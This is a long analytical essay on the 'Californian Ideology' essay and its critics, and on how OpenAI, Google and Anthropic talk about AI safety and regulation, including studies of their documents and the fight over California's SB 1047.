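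Winner had criticized each of the computer enthusiasts' four assumptions. Barbrook and Cameron were more interested in how people with opposed politics had come to share the same hopes.

### An alliance of hippies and entrepreneurs

Barbrook and Cameron attributed the new outlook to a "loose alliance of writers, hackers, capitalists and artists" on the American West Coast. The outlook combined the free spirit of the hippies with the ambition of young business people. A generation earlier the two camps had fought in the streets. In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment.

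Barbrook and Cameron thought the alliance was possible because of technological determinism, the belief that technology pushes society in a particular direction whatever people decide. In the 1960s the media theorist Marshall McLuhan taught that electronic media would break the power of big business and big government by giving power to individuals. This encouraged radicals in the San Francisco Bay Area to set up community radio stations, video collectives and computer clubs. They expected an "electronic agora", a public square where everyone could speak without fear of censorship.

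The free-market right expected the same machines to produce an electronic marketplace, in which competition would replace monopoly and the state would lose most of its power. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, and his advisers, the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, held this view. Howard Rheingold, who wrote about online communities, expected an agora where people would give information away and the resulting "gift economy" would replace corporate capitalism. The two futures conflict, but anyone who believed technology would bring freedom by itself did not have to choose between them.

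The essay's social explanation centres on a "virtual class", a term that Barbrook and Cameron borrowed from Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein. It covers engineers, computer scientists, game developers and other skilled workers in computing and the media. Employers could not put them on an assembly line or replace them with machines, so they hired them on fixed-term contracts. These workers were well paid and had considerable control over when and where they worked, but they had no guarantee of another contract. They resented interference from anyone in authority, yet could not challenge the market they depended on. Hostility to government let them feel rebellious without quarrelling with their employers. They could blame the state for funding the arms industry if they leaned left, or for regulating business if they leaned right.

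### Public money and missing people

The free-market account of the internet left out who had paid for it. Barbrook and Cameron pointed to the military and university budgets that had built the network and subsidised its use. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War, and for decades the government bought aircraft, missiles and electronics from Californian companies. Unpaid enthusiasts also built the first personal computers and wrote many of the internet's important programs. When Japanese firms threatened the American microchip industry, California's libertarian executives joined a state-sponsored cartel.

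This history of public funding refutes the claim that free markets created the internet. But the practical question in 1995 was whether markets should take over from that point. The history is weaker evidence on that question and does not settle it, because a government may be good at starting a network and bad at running one.

Barbrook and Cameron also wrote that the story left out residents of poor inner-city districts, which telephone companies were avoiding, and the badly paid, non-union workers who made the chips in unhealthy factories. The enthusiasts often called their goal a "Jeffersonian democracy", after Thomas Jefferson, the main author of the Declaration of Independence. Barbrook and Cameron replied that Jefferson had owned nearly 200 slaves. They also accused *Wired* of denouncing any demand that telephone companies connect everyone and calling it a threat to progress.

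Barbrook and Cameron's best evidence that another path existed was Minitel, a French network that the state telephone company launched in 1981. The company gave a free terminal to anyone who would do without a paper directory, and millions of people used the system to book tickets, chat and organise politically. The American path was therefore a choice, but its supporters described it as almost a law of nature. Some AI developers now say something similar, that somebody will build advanced AI whatever they do. The philosophers would call this a fault of modality, because it presents a choice as a necessity. Barbrook and Cameron partly shared the fault, since they wrote that competition would eventually force every major industrial economy to connect its population, which left people to decide only how.

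### Why the case fits Gramsci

The most committed believers Barbrook and Cameron describe are editors and well-paid technicians, so the ideology is not simply a self-serving story of freedom that technology companies told a gullible public. Many members of the virtual class, they wrote, "want to be seduced". These people would like to think that the electronic marketplace can solve America's social problems without any sacrifice on their part.

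Gramsci's hegemony, or leadership by consent, describes this better because each partner got something real:

- Entrepreneurs got inventive employees who saw work as self-expression and distrusted regulators.
- The employees got high pay and autonomy, and kept the cultural freedoms that the hippies had won.
- Community activists got a network on which people really did share information for nothing.
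- Republicans got a fashionable ally. As Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, recalls, *Wired* put Gingrich on its cover in August 1995.

The alliance harmed people outside it. It also weakened the old radical programme, because most of the virtual class had stopped working for the egalitarian society the hippies had imagined.

In an interview with Nathan Schneider, *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), Barbrook recalled what Cameron had noticed about the people pioneering the internet in London in the 1990s. Almost all of them read the left-leaning *Guardian*, and the designers and programmers whom the two men hoped to recruit as students opposed privatising the health service. When the subject turned to the internet, they repeated free-market arguments from *Wired* that contradicted these convictions. This is an anecdote about people the two men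 knew, but nobody in it is lying, and their views resemble what Gramsci called common sense, a mixture of ideas that do not fit together.

Rossetto was almost certainly sincere as well. According to Reason's *We're Creating Our Own Evolutionary Next Step*, he co-wrote a cover story for *The New York Times Magazine* in 1971 that declared liberalism, conservatism and left-wing radicalism all bankrupt and championed individual freedom. He held these opinions more than twenty years before he had a technology magazine to sell, so he did not adopt them for the money, though the money may have given them a larger audience. A belief can still be ideological in the critical sense when everyone who spreads it is sincere, because it can still mislead people and protect an unfair arrangement.

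Barbrook might not welcome the comparison with Gramsci. He took the essay's title from Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology*. He told Schneider that their title referred to a kind of politics that could have arisen only in the Germany of the 1840s, not to a way of thinking shared by all Germans. He thought the mixture of hippie culture and free-market economics was equally particular to the California of the 1990s. He also dismissed Stuart Hall, the British cultural theorist who did much to bring Gramsci into media studies, and insisted that ideology is "an epiphenomenon", a by-product that has no power of its own and does not create reality.

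If Barbrook meant this strictly, he gave up half of his own charge, because a by-product that changes nothing cannot help keep an unjust arrangement in place. Yet in the same interview he said that the ideology was aimed at technicians and designers "to mobilize them behind big capital and corporations", which would be a large effect. Andreas Hepp, Anne Schmitz and Nathan Schneider give a different account of its function in *Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (2023). They think it legitimates the virtual class by presenting these workers as the people who will secure everyone's future prosperity. Supporting Barbrook's account would take evidence that the workers accepted worse terms than they would otherwise have demanded, while supporting the other would take evidence that outsiders deferred to them.

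### The people who carried the belief

Barbrook and Cameron described an alliance without saying much about how its members met. The historian Fred Turner traced those connections in his 2006 book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*. As Hepp and colleagues summarise it, Turner followed a network of people around Stewart Brand, who in 1968 began publishing the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools that individuals could use to educate themselves and shape their surroundings. The network brought ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, to people who wanted to build new kinds of community. The Homebrew Computer Club, where hobbyists worked out what a personal computer might be, had close ties to the network, as did The WELL, an early online community, and *Wired*.

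Several critics had explained talk of an "electronic frontier" as the return of an old American myth. In *Cyberspace as the New Frontier*, Turner argued that it owed more to the "deliberate efforts" of one group of people, who made computers, wrote software, advised companies or worked in universities. Such efforts can be sincere, but critics can look for evidence of them in records of who published whom and who sat on which board.

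The profile of Rossetto in Edge's *Digerati* credits him with inventing the *Wired* culture and claims that it did not exist before him. Turner's history makes that hard to accept. The profile also reports that Rossetto and his partners were turned down for a year before Nicholas Negroponte became their first investor, with $75,000. This suggests that the computer industry was not eager to fund a mouthpiece. Advertisers may later have rewarded opinions they liked, but Barbrook and Cameron offered no evidence that they did.

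Turner's work also corrects the essay. Barbrook and Cameron had described a radical left that lost its battles with the American establishment and then accepted the market. Barbrook now praises Turner for showing that the editors of *Wired* came out of a commune-building wing of the counterculture that was never on the left. He said the *Whole Earth Catalog* ignored the Vietnam War and trade unions. If so, these people had fewer objections to the market to overcome, and their later alliance with business is less bizarre than the essay made it sound.

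### The replies

*Mute* printed or posted seven responses. Rossetto called the essay an "utterly laughable Marxist/Fabian kneejerk". He also argued that wealthy early adopters pay high prices for new devices, which finances improvement and mass production, and that prices then fall until most people can afford one. On this view, the gap between the connected and the unconnected in 1995 was a necessary stage in the technology's spread. An encyclopedia article also called *The Californian Ideology* quotes his argument about Europe, where he wrote that large firms such as Siemens and Philips conspired with bureaucrats to pour taxes into technology projects that almost always failed, while high taxes discouraged everyone else from buying computers.

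The first argument has held up fairly well on access. Most people in rich countries got online, so the lasting division that Barbrook and Cameron feared between the "information-rich" and the "information-poor" did not take the form they expected. This does not show that public subsidy would have been slower, and Minitel suggests that it can be fast. But Minitel also supports Rossetto's case, because Barbrook and Cameron admitted that its technology was already dated, and Barbrook now says that getting Europe's national telephone monopolies to build a shared version would have been really difficult. The Italian writer Franco Berardi, who had no stake in *Wired*, likewise thought that Europe's technological decline was evidence against a European model of state intervention.

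Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that faith in technology was hardly typical of that counterculture. His objection fits Turner's account, which describes one particular network. The game designer Celia Pearce accepted much of the essay's diagnosis but not its portrait of a comfortable elite. She said the people she knew took "tremendous personal risk" and taught one another what they had just learned. David Hudson, who edited the online journal *Rewired*, thought Barbrook and Cameron had mistaken one magazine's position for the beliefs of a whole industry. Gary Kamiya of *Salon* found their main points valid but their attempt to tie high-tech libertarianism to racism "ludicrous". His second criticism has merit, because the essay infers programmers' motives from the votes of angry white men in 1994, without evidence about how programmers voted.

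### Cheap publishing and concentrated attention

Rossetto made his most testable claims in an interview with Hudson, *What Kind of Libertarian?* (1996). He said that the internet had 500,000 websites while television had three networks, and that anyone with a computer could publish at "a derisory cost" compared with buying a press and finding distributors. He added that nobody controlled the internet or could control it, that large companies were afraid, and that Microsoft might have taken on more than it could handle.

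He was right about cost. Ten years later, a contributor to Cato Unbound's *Liberation* (2006) recalled the old saying that freedom of the press belongs to the man who owns one, and added that "now everybody owns one". The contributor admitted that the radical libertarian changes his generation dreamed of had not arrived, but still expected them.

Being able to publish online does not guarantee readers. Millions of Americans kept blogs by 2009, when the political scientist Matthew Hindman published *The Myth of Digital Democracy*, but he found that only a few dozen political bloggers had as many readers as a typical college newspaper. Control over what people find has also become concentrated. In August 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and noted that it handled nearly 90 per cent of American search queries in 2020.

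Rossetto's forecast was thus half right. Individuals can now publish, which matters a great deal to someone with a small audience or an unpopular opinion, but a few companies decide what most people see. Uluorta and Quill (2022) argue in *The Californian Ideology Revisited* that the electronic agora turned into largely unregulated social media, and the electronic marketplace into an economy of platforms and surveillance. Some workers and users have tried to own platforms cooperatively, but Hepp and colleagues judge that they have not seriously challenged venture-backed companies.

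The publisher of Barbrook and Cameron's *The Internet Revolution* (2015), an anniversary edition, declared that the corporate takeover of the internet and the exposure of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) had vindicated the essay. This overstates the case, because these events show that the Californian prophecy was wrong, but not that people's belief in it caused the outcome. The NSA is also a state agency, so its conduct is an awkward argument for more state involvement. China is a similarly awkward example, because it kept American platforms out and built a thriving internet industry, as Barbrook and Cameron thought a determined government could, but did so with censorship that they would not have wanted.

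### From polemic to set text

Barbrook says he and Cameron wrote the essay while setting up a master's course in hypermedia studies, partly to work out why their course should differ from what came out of California and partly to attract students. They were too busy to do any research in the Bay Area, so they worked from books, magazines and what they could find online. It also helped that Barbrook had grown up with a father who taught American politics.

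The essay spread through nettime, a mailing list whose largely European subscribers treated it as a manifesto. Many praised it for being anti-American, although it deliberately praised California's do-it-yourself culture. Later, it appeared on a reading list at a Californian university, and writers used the phrase "Californian Ideology" without citing it. "If you survive long enough, polemic becomes canon," Barbrook told Schneider. The essay's success is poor evidence that its analysis was right, because its readers, like those of *Wired*, had their own reasons to like what they read.

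Exposing the ideology did not weaken it much. Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* when the essay came out, wrote in *The California Ideology* that he had first thought the ideology was imaginary but had since become "more sympathetic to its reality". He remembered hearing the term in the 1980s, before Barbrook and Cameron published it. By 2025, Schneider reported, the critique had become "a badge of honor for the new tech right". Genetic criticism is meant to make people drop a belief by showing them where it came from, but some on the tech right were pleased to learn the origins of theirs.

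### Who believed it, and what difference it made

Barbrook and Cameron quoted spokesmen for the Californian ideology and inferred the opinions of a class from them, without measuring how many people held the ideology. A survey of engineers and designers could have shown whether most of them shared the views of *Wired* or just read it for news about computers. It could also have shown whether contract workers believed in the ideology more firmly than those with secure jobs, as the essay's explanation implies.

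They also did not show what the belief changed. Rossetto told Hudson that *Wired* had very little impact in Washington, where far richer interests were at work. He cited the telecommunications law that Congress had passed that year, which included restrictions on online speech that the magazine opposed. Rossetto had reason to play down his influence when critics accused him of having too much, but there is a serious rival explanation, which is that telephone and cable companies would have lobbied for favourable rules whatever programmers believed. To show that the ideology mattered, a critic would have to find officials who adopted its arguments despite pressure from lobbyists, or compare similar decisions in places where the belief was strong and where it was weak.

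During the boom of the late 1990s, companies kept luring students away from Barbrook's own course with what he called "ludicrously large salaries". The students had read the critique of the Californian ideology with the men who wrote it, so their departures are limited evidence that pay helped tie skilled workers to the industry.

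## What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say in their safety documents

Researchers studying AI companies' safety claims have worked more methodically than Barbrook and Cameron, who wrote from whatever material they had to hand. They have collected a fixed set of documents and labelled them passage by passage. In *What is Safety?*, presented at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, De, Lima and Zou (2026) did this for three developers of general-purpose chatbots: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude).

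Their method was critical discourse analysis, which involves reading texts closely to work out how wording, examples and omissions give some people authority and make some arrangements seem normal. It assumes that language helps create social relations as well as describe them. On this view, a company that calls itself a steward of AI is also inviting readers to treat it as one.

### How the study worked

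De and colleagues picked the companies by market share. They considered Microsoft but dropped it because most of its documents addressed business customers. They searched each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and removed irrelevant pages and those by outside authors. The collection, finished by July 2025, contained 75 documents: 38 updates on policies, committees and the like, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages.

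De read a random selection of the documents and drafted labels for what passages were about, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". De and Lima then separately labelled five more documents per company, compared results and revised the list. They repeated this process before De labelled the whole set. Further labels, such as "Cautious Innovation" and "Metaphors", recorded how the companies made their points. Finally, the team compared the two sets of labels, looking for what the companies implied or left out. They published the documents and the list of labels so others can check their work, but they give no figure for how often the two coders agreed.

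The search terms included "responsibility" and "accountability", so it is unsurprising that these themes are prominent in the documents. What the companies wrote about them is more informative.

### Who is responsible, and who has to answer

The study's main finding depends on the distinction between responsibility and accountability, which people often use interchangeably. De and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean a duty to prevent harm, and "accountability" to mean an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. For example, many people can share responsibility for the safety of a bridge, but if it collapses, somebody has to explain and justify what happened.

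The companies wrote freely about responsibility. OpenAI declared that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", using the term for a trustee's legal duty to beneficiaries. Beneficiaries can sue a trustee who breaches that duty, but it is hard to see who would sue on humanity's behalf. Google asked governments and civil society for guidance, put companies at the "frontline of defense" against bad actors, and gave users a list of prohibited uses. Anthropic wrote that it could not do the work alone. De and colleagues conclude that the companies presented themselves as diligent while leaving it unclear who would face consequences when harm occurred.

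This conclusion needs correcting for Google. The Google text they quote most often is *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a white paper with a chapter on legal liability. Google wrote that "persons or organizations" must be ultimately responsible for AI systems within their design or control. It rejected legal personhood for machines, partly because wrongdoers could hide behind them. It was less definite about firms that supply AI to other businesses. It opposed holding these suppliers strictly liable, which would make them pay for harm without proof that they had been careless, and suggested that governments consider capping damages in some fields. Overall, Google held that someone must answer under existing law and that lawmakers should be slow to increase suppliers' liability. A critic can call this position self-serving, but it is not especially vague.

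The white paper also predates ChatGPT by nearly four years. Biometric Update reported on it in February 2019, in *White paper lays out Google position on government involvement in AI*. De and colleagues set no limit on the age of a document, and their account of how companies talk about generative AI mixes texts from very different periods.

Since the researchers finished collecting their material, the companies' proposals have become more specific and have diverged. Anthropic (2026) proposed a law under which every large developer would name the corporate officer primarily accountable for its safety plan, and independent evaluators would publish reviews of its risk reports. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed that auditors report confidentially to an industry-funded regulator supervised by the federal government, and that companies be able to respond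 to the findings before a report became final. Anthropic's scheme would make companies much more accountable to the public than Google's would.

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, the media scholar Gondwe (2026) wants the public to receive summaries of those audits. He also objects that Google would create a new institution only for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would leave everyday uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, mostly to existing law. He argues that such law usually depends on identifying one wrongful act by one responsible party, whereas these systems spread a decision over several firms, data sources and managers. This is a better version of the complaint about accountability because it identifies who would struggle to find anyone to hold to account. Gondwe adds that nobody should dismiss the plan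 simply because Google wrote it.

### Experts, endless testing and nuclear power

De and colleagues also examined how the companies establish that they are the right people to manage AI. OpenAI argues in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge of the technology to influence its effects on society. When OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, it listed the board members and technical staff who would serve on it and the former security officials it would consult, including a retired general. Anthropic publicised that the head of a national security think tank had been appointed to the trust that helps guide its leadership. De and colleagues treat such lists as a way of performing authority. The lists are also ordinary disclosure, and a company that kept the names secret would deserve more suspicion. OpenAI's list showed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the committee,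 which is a good reason to doubt the committee's independence.

De and colleagues find a subtler claim to authority in Google's white paper. Google wrote that "self- and co-regulatory approaches will remain the most effective practical way" to deal with AI problems in the vast majority of cases. It added that some contentious uses are so momentous that leaving them to companies would be undemocratic. De and colleagues argue that by treating outside control as the exception, Google made itself the steward of everything else. This is a shrewd reading of the two statements together, but they end the first quotation just before Google's qualification, "within the boundaries already set by sector-specific regulation". With those words restored, Google was defending the existing mixture of law and self-regulation, a more modest position.

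All three companies described safety as work that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and gave this as a reason to release systems gradually and learn from their use. The study argues that stressing unpredictability gives a company leeway to fail, since it can present any failure as unforeseeable. But OpenAI's statement is true, and it applies to other products. Drug regulators monitor medicines after approval because trials miss rare side effects. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine, though, while OpenAI decided for itself when it had learned enough in the lab.

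The companies also compared AI with older dangerous technologies. Anthropic cited radiation monitoring and inspections at nuclear power stations, and test flights of new aircraft. Google cited the treaty on outer space and the 1970s agreement among biologists to restrict some genetic experiments. De and colleagues think these comparisons lend the companies the authority of serious, well-run fields.

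Critics can use the companies' comparisons with nuclear power and aviation for an immanent critique, which judges the companies by standards they invoke themselves. Public authorities license nuclear stations and aircraft and can shut them down or ground them, so a company that makes these comparisons should be ready to say whether it would accept the same control. Google's white paper also cited nuclear plants as a precedent for capping liability, so the comparison can be used to argue for protecting companies as well as for imposing duties on them.

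### OpenAI's vocabulary and the executives' essays

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8 per cent, contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the articles used such words 7 times, "risk" 386 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. The article that mentioned ethics most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title had included the word. The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company.

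Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI came to treat ethics as part of safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In their view, this gives technical staff more say over what matters and sidelines social scientists and the communities AI affects. The counts are convincing evidence of a change in vocabulary but weaker evidence of a change in concerns, since a company can work on discrimination or child safety without using the word "ethics".

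Word counts can mislead. In the team's data, "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, long before OpenAI wrote much about government, because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The team caught this by reading the phrases around the word. They are less careful when they describe the results as evidence of "ethics washing", which usually means talking about ethics to improve one's reputation. OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, so the term fits it poorly. The charge would make more sense if talk of safety now served that purpose, but the team would need evidence about OpenAI's reputation to show that it does.

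Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied two texts by each of seven prominent executives and investors, including Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen admitted no risks in the remaining text, a manifesto. Five of the seven favoured the doctrine more in their second text than in their first.

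Pérez-Urbina gave each text a score by labelling its sentences, weighting the labels and adjusting for length:

adherence = P − A

Here P is the weighted number of statements per thousand words that support the doctrine, and A is the weighted number that oppose it. Admitting a risk adds 1 to A, while proposing a technical remedy adds 2 to P. A thousand-word text that describes a security flaw in one sentence and a software fix in the next would therefore have a net score of +1, in favor of the doctrine. Many software problems have software solutions, so the score cannot distinguish misplaced faith in technology from a correct diagnosis. Pérez-Urbina treats the scores only as a guide to which passages deserve closer reading. They still showed real differences, with Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scoring strongly against the doctrine and Andreessen's texts strongly for it.

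### What close reading can establish

Linguists have long complained that critical discourse analysts read their politics into texts, follow no clear procedure and seldom test their claims on anyone else. Pérez-Urbina lists these objections and designed his scoring to answer them. De and colleagues concede that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise. Careful labelling addresses the complaint about procedure, but it cannot provide facts that are missing from the texts.

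One such fact is whether a claim is true. To find out whether a company exaggerates its testing, someone has to look at the tests. De and colleagues used only public documents and acknowledge that these may not reflect what happens inside the firms. They still write that talk of participation often "masks" merely symbolic engagement. To know that, they would have to find out whether anyone the companies consulted ever changed a decision.

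The studies also cannot show that companies keep making a claim because it benefits them. Mentions of safety on OpenAI's website rose sharply in 2023, which is consistent with the company having found a useful message. But a sincere company would also have written more about safety that year, because ChatGPT had just gained a vast public and governments had begun asking about its dangers. Vague language may also have an innocent cause. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on a definition. A 2022 White House document counted protection from discrimination as part of safety, while a 2024 Californian bill was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A company that writes for both audiences has reason to keep the word vague. Wang does not consider such language harmless, because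 some ways of talking about safety still serve particular commercial and political interests.

None of the three studies tested how readers respond. De and colleagues chose pages by their rank in a search engine, which is at best a rough sign of how many people see them. They did not cover what the companies tell legislators in meetings or investors in share documents, where a misleading statement can have legal consequences. Both they and Pérez-Urbina recommend surveys and experiments to find out how audiences respond.

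More seriously, almost nothing a company could write would count in its favour. De and colleagues interpret a company's acceptance of responsibility as a claim to authority, and its sharing of responsibility as a way to blur accountability. They treat support for regulation as an attempt to shape it. Pérez-Urbina has a category for optimists who take risks seriously and propose political as well as technical remedies, but he suspects that even their moderation could be a "strategic shield". Elster's complaint that an ingenious writer can always find another function applies here too. These interpretations may all be right, but an analyst who wants to persuade a doubter should say beforehand what a candid safety document would look like.

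This is partly because the studies owe more to the French philosopher Michel Foucault and later theorists of discourse than to Marx. Foucault studied how ways of speaking, in medicine for example, determine what counts as knowledge and who may speak with authority. He was wary of the word "ideology" because it suggests that the critic knows the truth. An analyst who follows him can show how companies came to be seen as the natural experts on "AI safety" without proving anyone wrong or tracing anyone's profits. But the analysis does not show whether the companies deserve their authority, because every discourse exercises power in this sense, including that of the scholars who criticise AI companies.

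Pérez-Urbina stays closer to the older tradition. He follows the linguist Norman Fairclough, who holds that ideology is most powerful when people take it for common sense and no longer notice it, an idea similar to Gramsci's. Pérez-Urbina argues that if executives keep following each admitted risk with a technical fix, other remedies will start to look impractical to readers. Supporting this claim requires evidence of how readers respond.

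### Two readings of one passage

In *The case for targeted regulation*, from late 2024, Anthropic wrote, "Whatever regulations we arrive at should be as surgical as possible." It warned against burdens "unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand". It added that one of the worst outcomes for the cause of preventing catastrophe would be for people to associate it with burdensome or illogical rules.

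De and colleagues cite the passage as an example of resisting regulatory constraint while talking warmly about collaboration. A critic could add that everyone prefers surgery to butchery, so readers accept the metaphor before anyone has discussed a particular rule. The critic could also argue that because Anthropic did not define "burdensome", it could support regulation in general and still object to each law that went against its interests, and that by tying its preference to the prevention of catastrophe, it made people who want broader rules look like a danger to safety.

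Anthropic may have meant what it wrote, since pointless rules use up effort and goodwill that useful ones need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early laws could easily have been ineffective. In its document, Anthropic also admitted that the public and lawmakers "have no way to verify" whether any AI company keeps its safety promises. It asked for laws that would make companies publish their safety policies and test results, with some way to check their accuracy. A company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny had little reason to raise the problem of verification.

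The passage fits both readings, but they lead to different expectations about what Anthropic would do as evidence of the dangers grew. The company would keep asking for light rules if "surgical" was a polite word for weak, and would ask for stricter ones if the word reflected uncertainty.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. The accompanying framework calls for fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and it would not protect companies that comply from lawsuits under state law. In 2024 Anthropic had mentioned that a federal law could override state laws. Now it wanted any such override to be "surgical", a metaphor it had used before, so that states could keep regulating matters such as child safety.

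This favours the innocent reading, though not decisively. A proposal has no effect on a company until a legislature takes it up, and Anthropic left the choice of enforcement open and allowed that governments might start with a lighter version. Its conduct on particular bills is better evidence, especially the changes it requested when a bill was likely to pass. The most direct evidence would be internal messages from 2024 about which rules Anthropic meant "surgical" to exclude. They could show whether its staff were worried about useless paperwork, which would mean the critics have misread the passage, or about rules that would delay a release, which would mean the critics were right.

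## Company calls for regulation and the charge of regulatory capture

Since 2023, AI developers have repeatedly had to say which rules they would accept, and critics accuse some of them of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates. People use the term both for rules so expensive to follow that only large firms can comply, which keeps rivals out, and for rules so weak that they reassure the public but change nothing. Evidence for one is often evidence against the other, since a rule that costs firms nothing doesn't keep rivals out.

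### Altman asks for licences

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether developers of tools like Altman's should need a licence from an agency that could also revoke it. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for this and would be "enthusiastic" about such an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham she did not think Congress needed to create one.

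Licensing raises suspicion of capture because a firm without a licence cannot compete. Gary Marcus, a professor who also testified and supported a new agency, warned that Congress might appear to act while imposing so much paperwork that "only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that the interests an agency is supposed to regulate usually end up controlling it. Instead of an agency, he proposed giving people harmed by AI a clear right to sue.

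Altman had raised the problem himself, saying that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", and that a burden OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not would be a danger. He suggested requiring licences only for models above a certain amount of computing power or, preferably, for those with particular abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Most startups would never have needed a licence under this plan, but a startup catching up with OpenAI would have needed one just as it became a serious rival. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that having few companies at the cutting edge had some benefits, because there would be fewer to watch, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice.

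When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency. OpenAI seems to have dropped the idea once it was no longer useful. But this is hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to keep rivals out, because it had more serious competitors by 2025 and would have gained more from such a barrier. The change fits better with the simpler suspicion that asking for regulation won goodwill in 2023, when Congress was not close to passing any. Altman may also have changed his mind about the balance of risks. He had already warned in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China move ahead.

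### The fight over SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener tested the companies' calls for regulation in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that later replaced it. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm from models they directly controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that they would have needed to be able to switch those models off.

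Venture capitalists called this regulatory capture. On the Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) podcast *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, a speaker called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation". The argument was that large companies, with their many lawyers and lobbyists, would shape the definitions, while startups would have to leave the state. NVCA, the investors' trade association, made a similar case in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), warning of damage to innovation and to California's economy.

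If the largest developers had expected to benefit in this way, they would have had good reason to support the bill. But OpenAI (2024) opposed it, and ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had both written to Wiener with concerns. In its own letter to Wiener, a16z cited objections from "nearly every major developer and investor", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bill favored the major developers. A law may still entrench large companies that dislike it, but that would be a side effect and not anyone's strategy.

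Andreessen Horowitz had a better argument about open models, which developers release for others to run and adapt. A startup that never trains a large model would have had no direct duties under SB 1047, but it may build its product on a model released by a company such as Meta. If legal risk led Meta to stop releasing models, the startup would lose a source of models it depended on. It is uncertain whether the bill would have had this effect, partly because its liability and shutdown rules applied to models that developers directly controlled.

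OpenAI said it opposed Wiener's California AI safety bill because AI needed federal rules. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company's letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's request to Congress for an agency in his testimony, but it was also convenient while Congress was doing nothing.

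Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047 on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter. Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. The journalist JJ Lansing writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047. This is misleading, because the company offered to support the original bill if legislators amended it, and then leaned towards the amended version without quite endorsing it.

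The letter also gives some idea of what Anthropic meant when it called for "surgical" regulation. The company had objected to a new state division that would issue detailed guidance, with penalties possible before any harm occurred, and legislators removed the division. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred, the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it called "overly expansive". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the technology giants said little about those protections in their campaign against the bill.

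Most of these provisions would have constrained Anthropic itself, so the letter is better evidence that it wanted weak rules than that it wanted to shut out startups. Anthropic's explanation was that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. Its June 2026 proposal for blocking dangerous releases roughly fit that timetable.

People outside the industry also disagreed about the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not require licences. None of the four professors ran a company that the bill could have sheltered from competition. Nor was opposition limited to AI investors, since House Science Committee Democrats (2024) opposed the bill and wrote that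 substantial problems remained even after the amendments.

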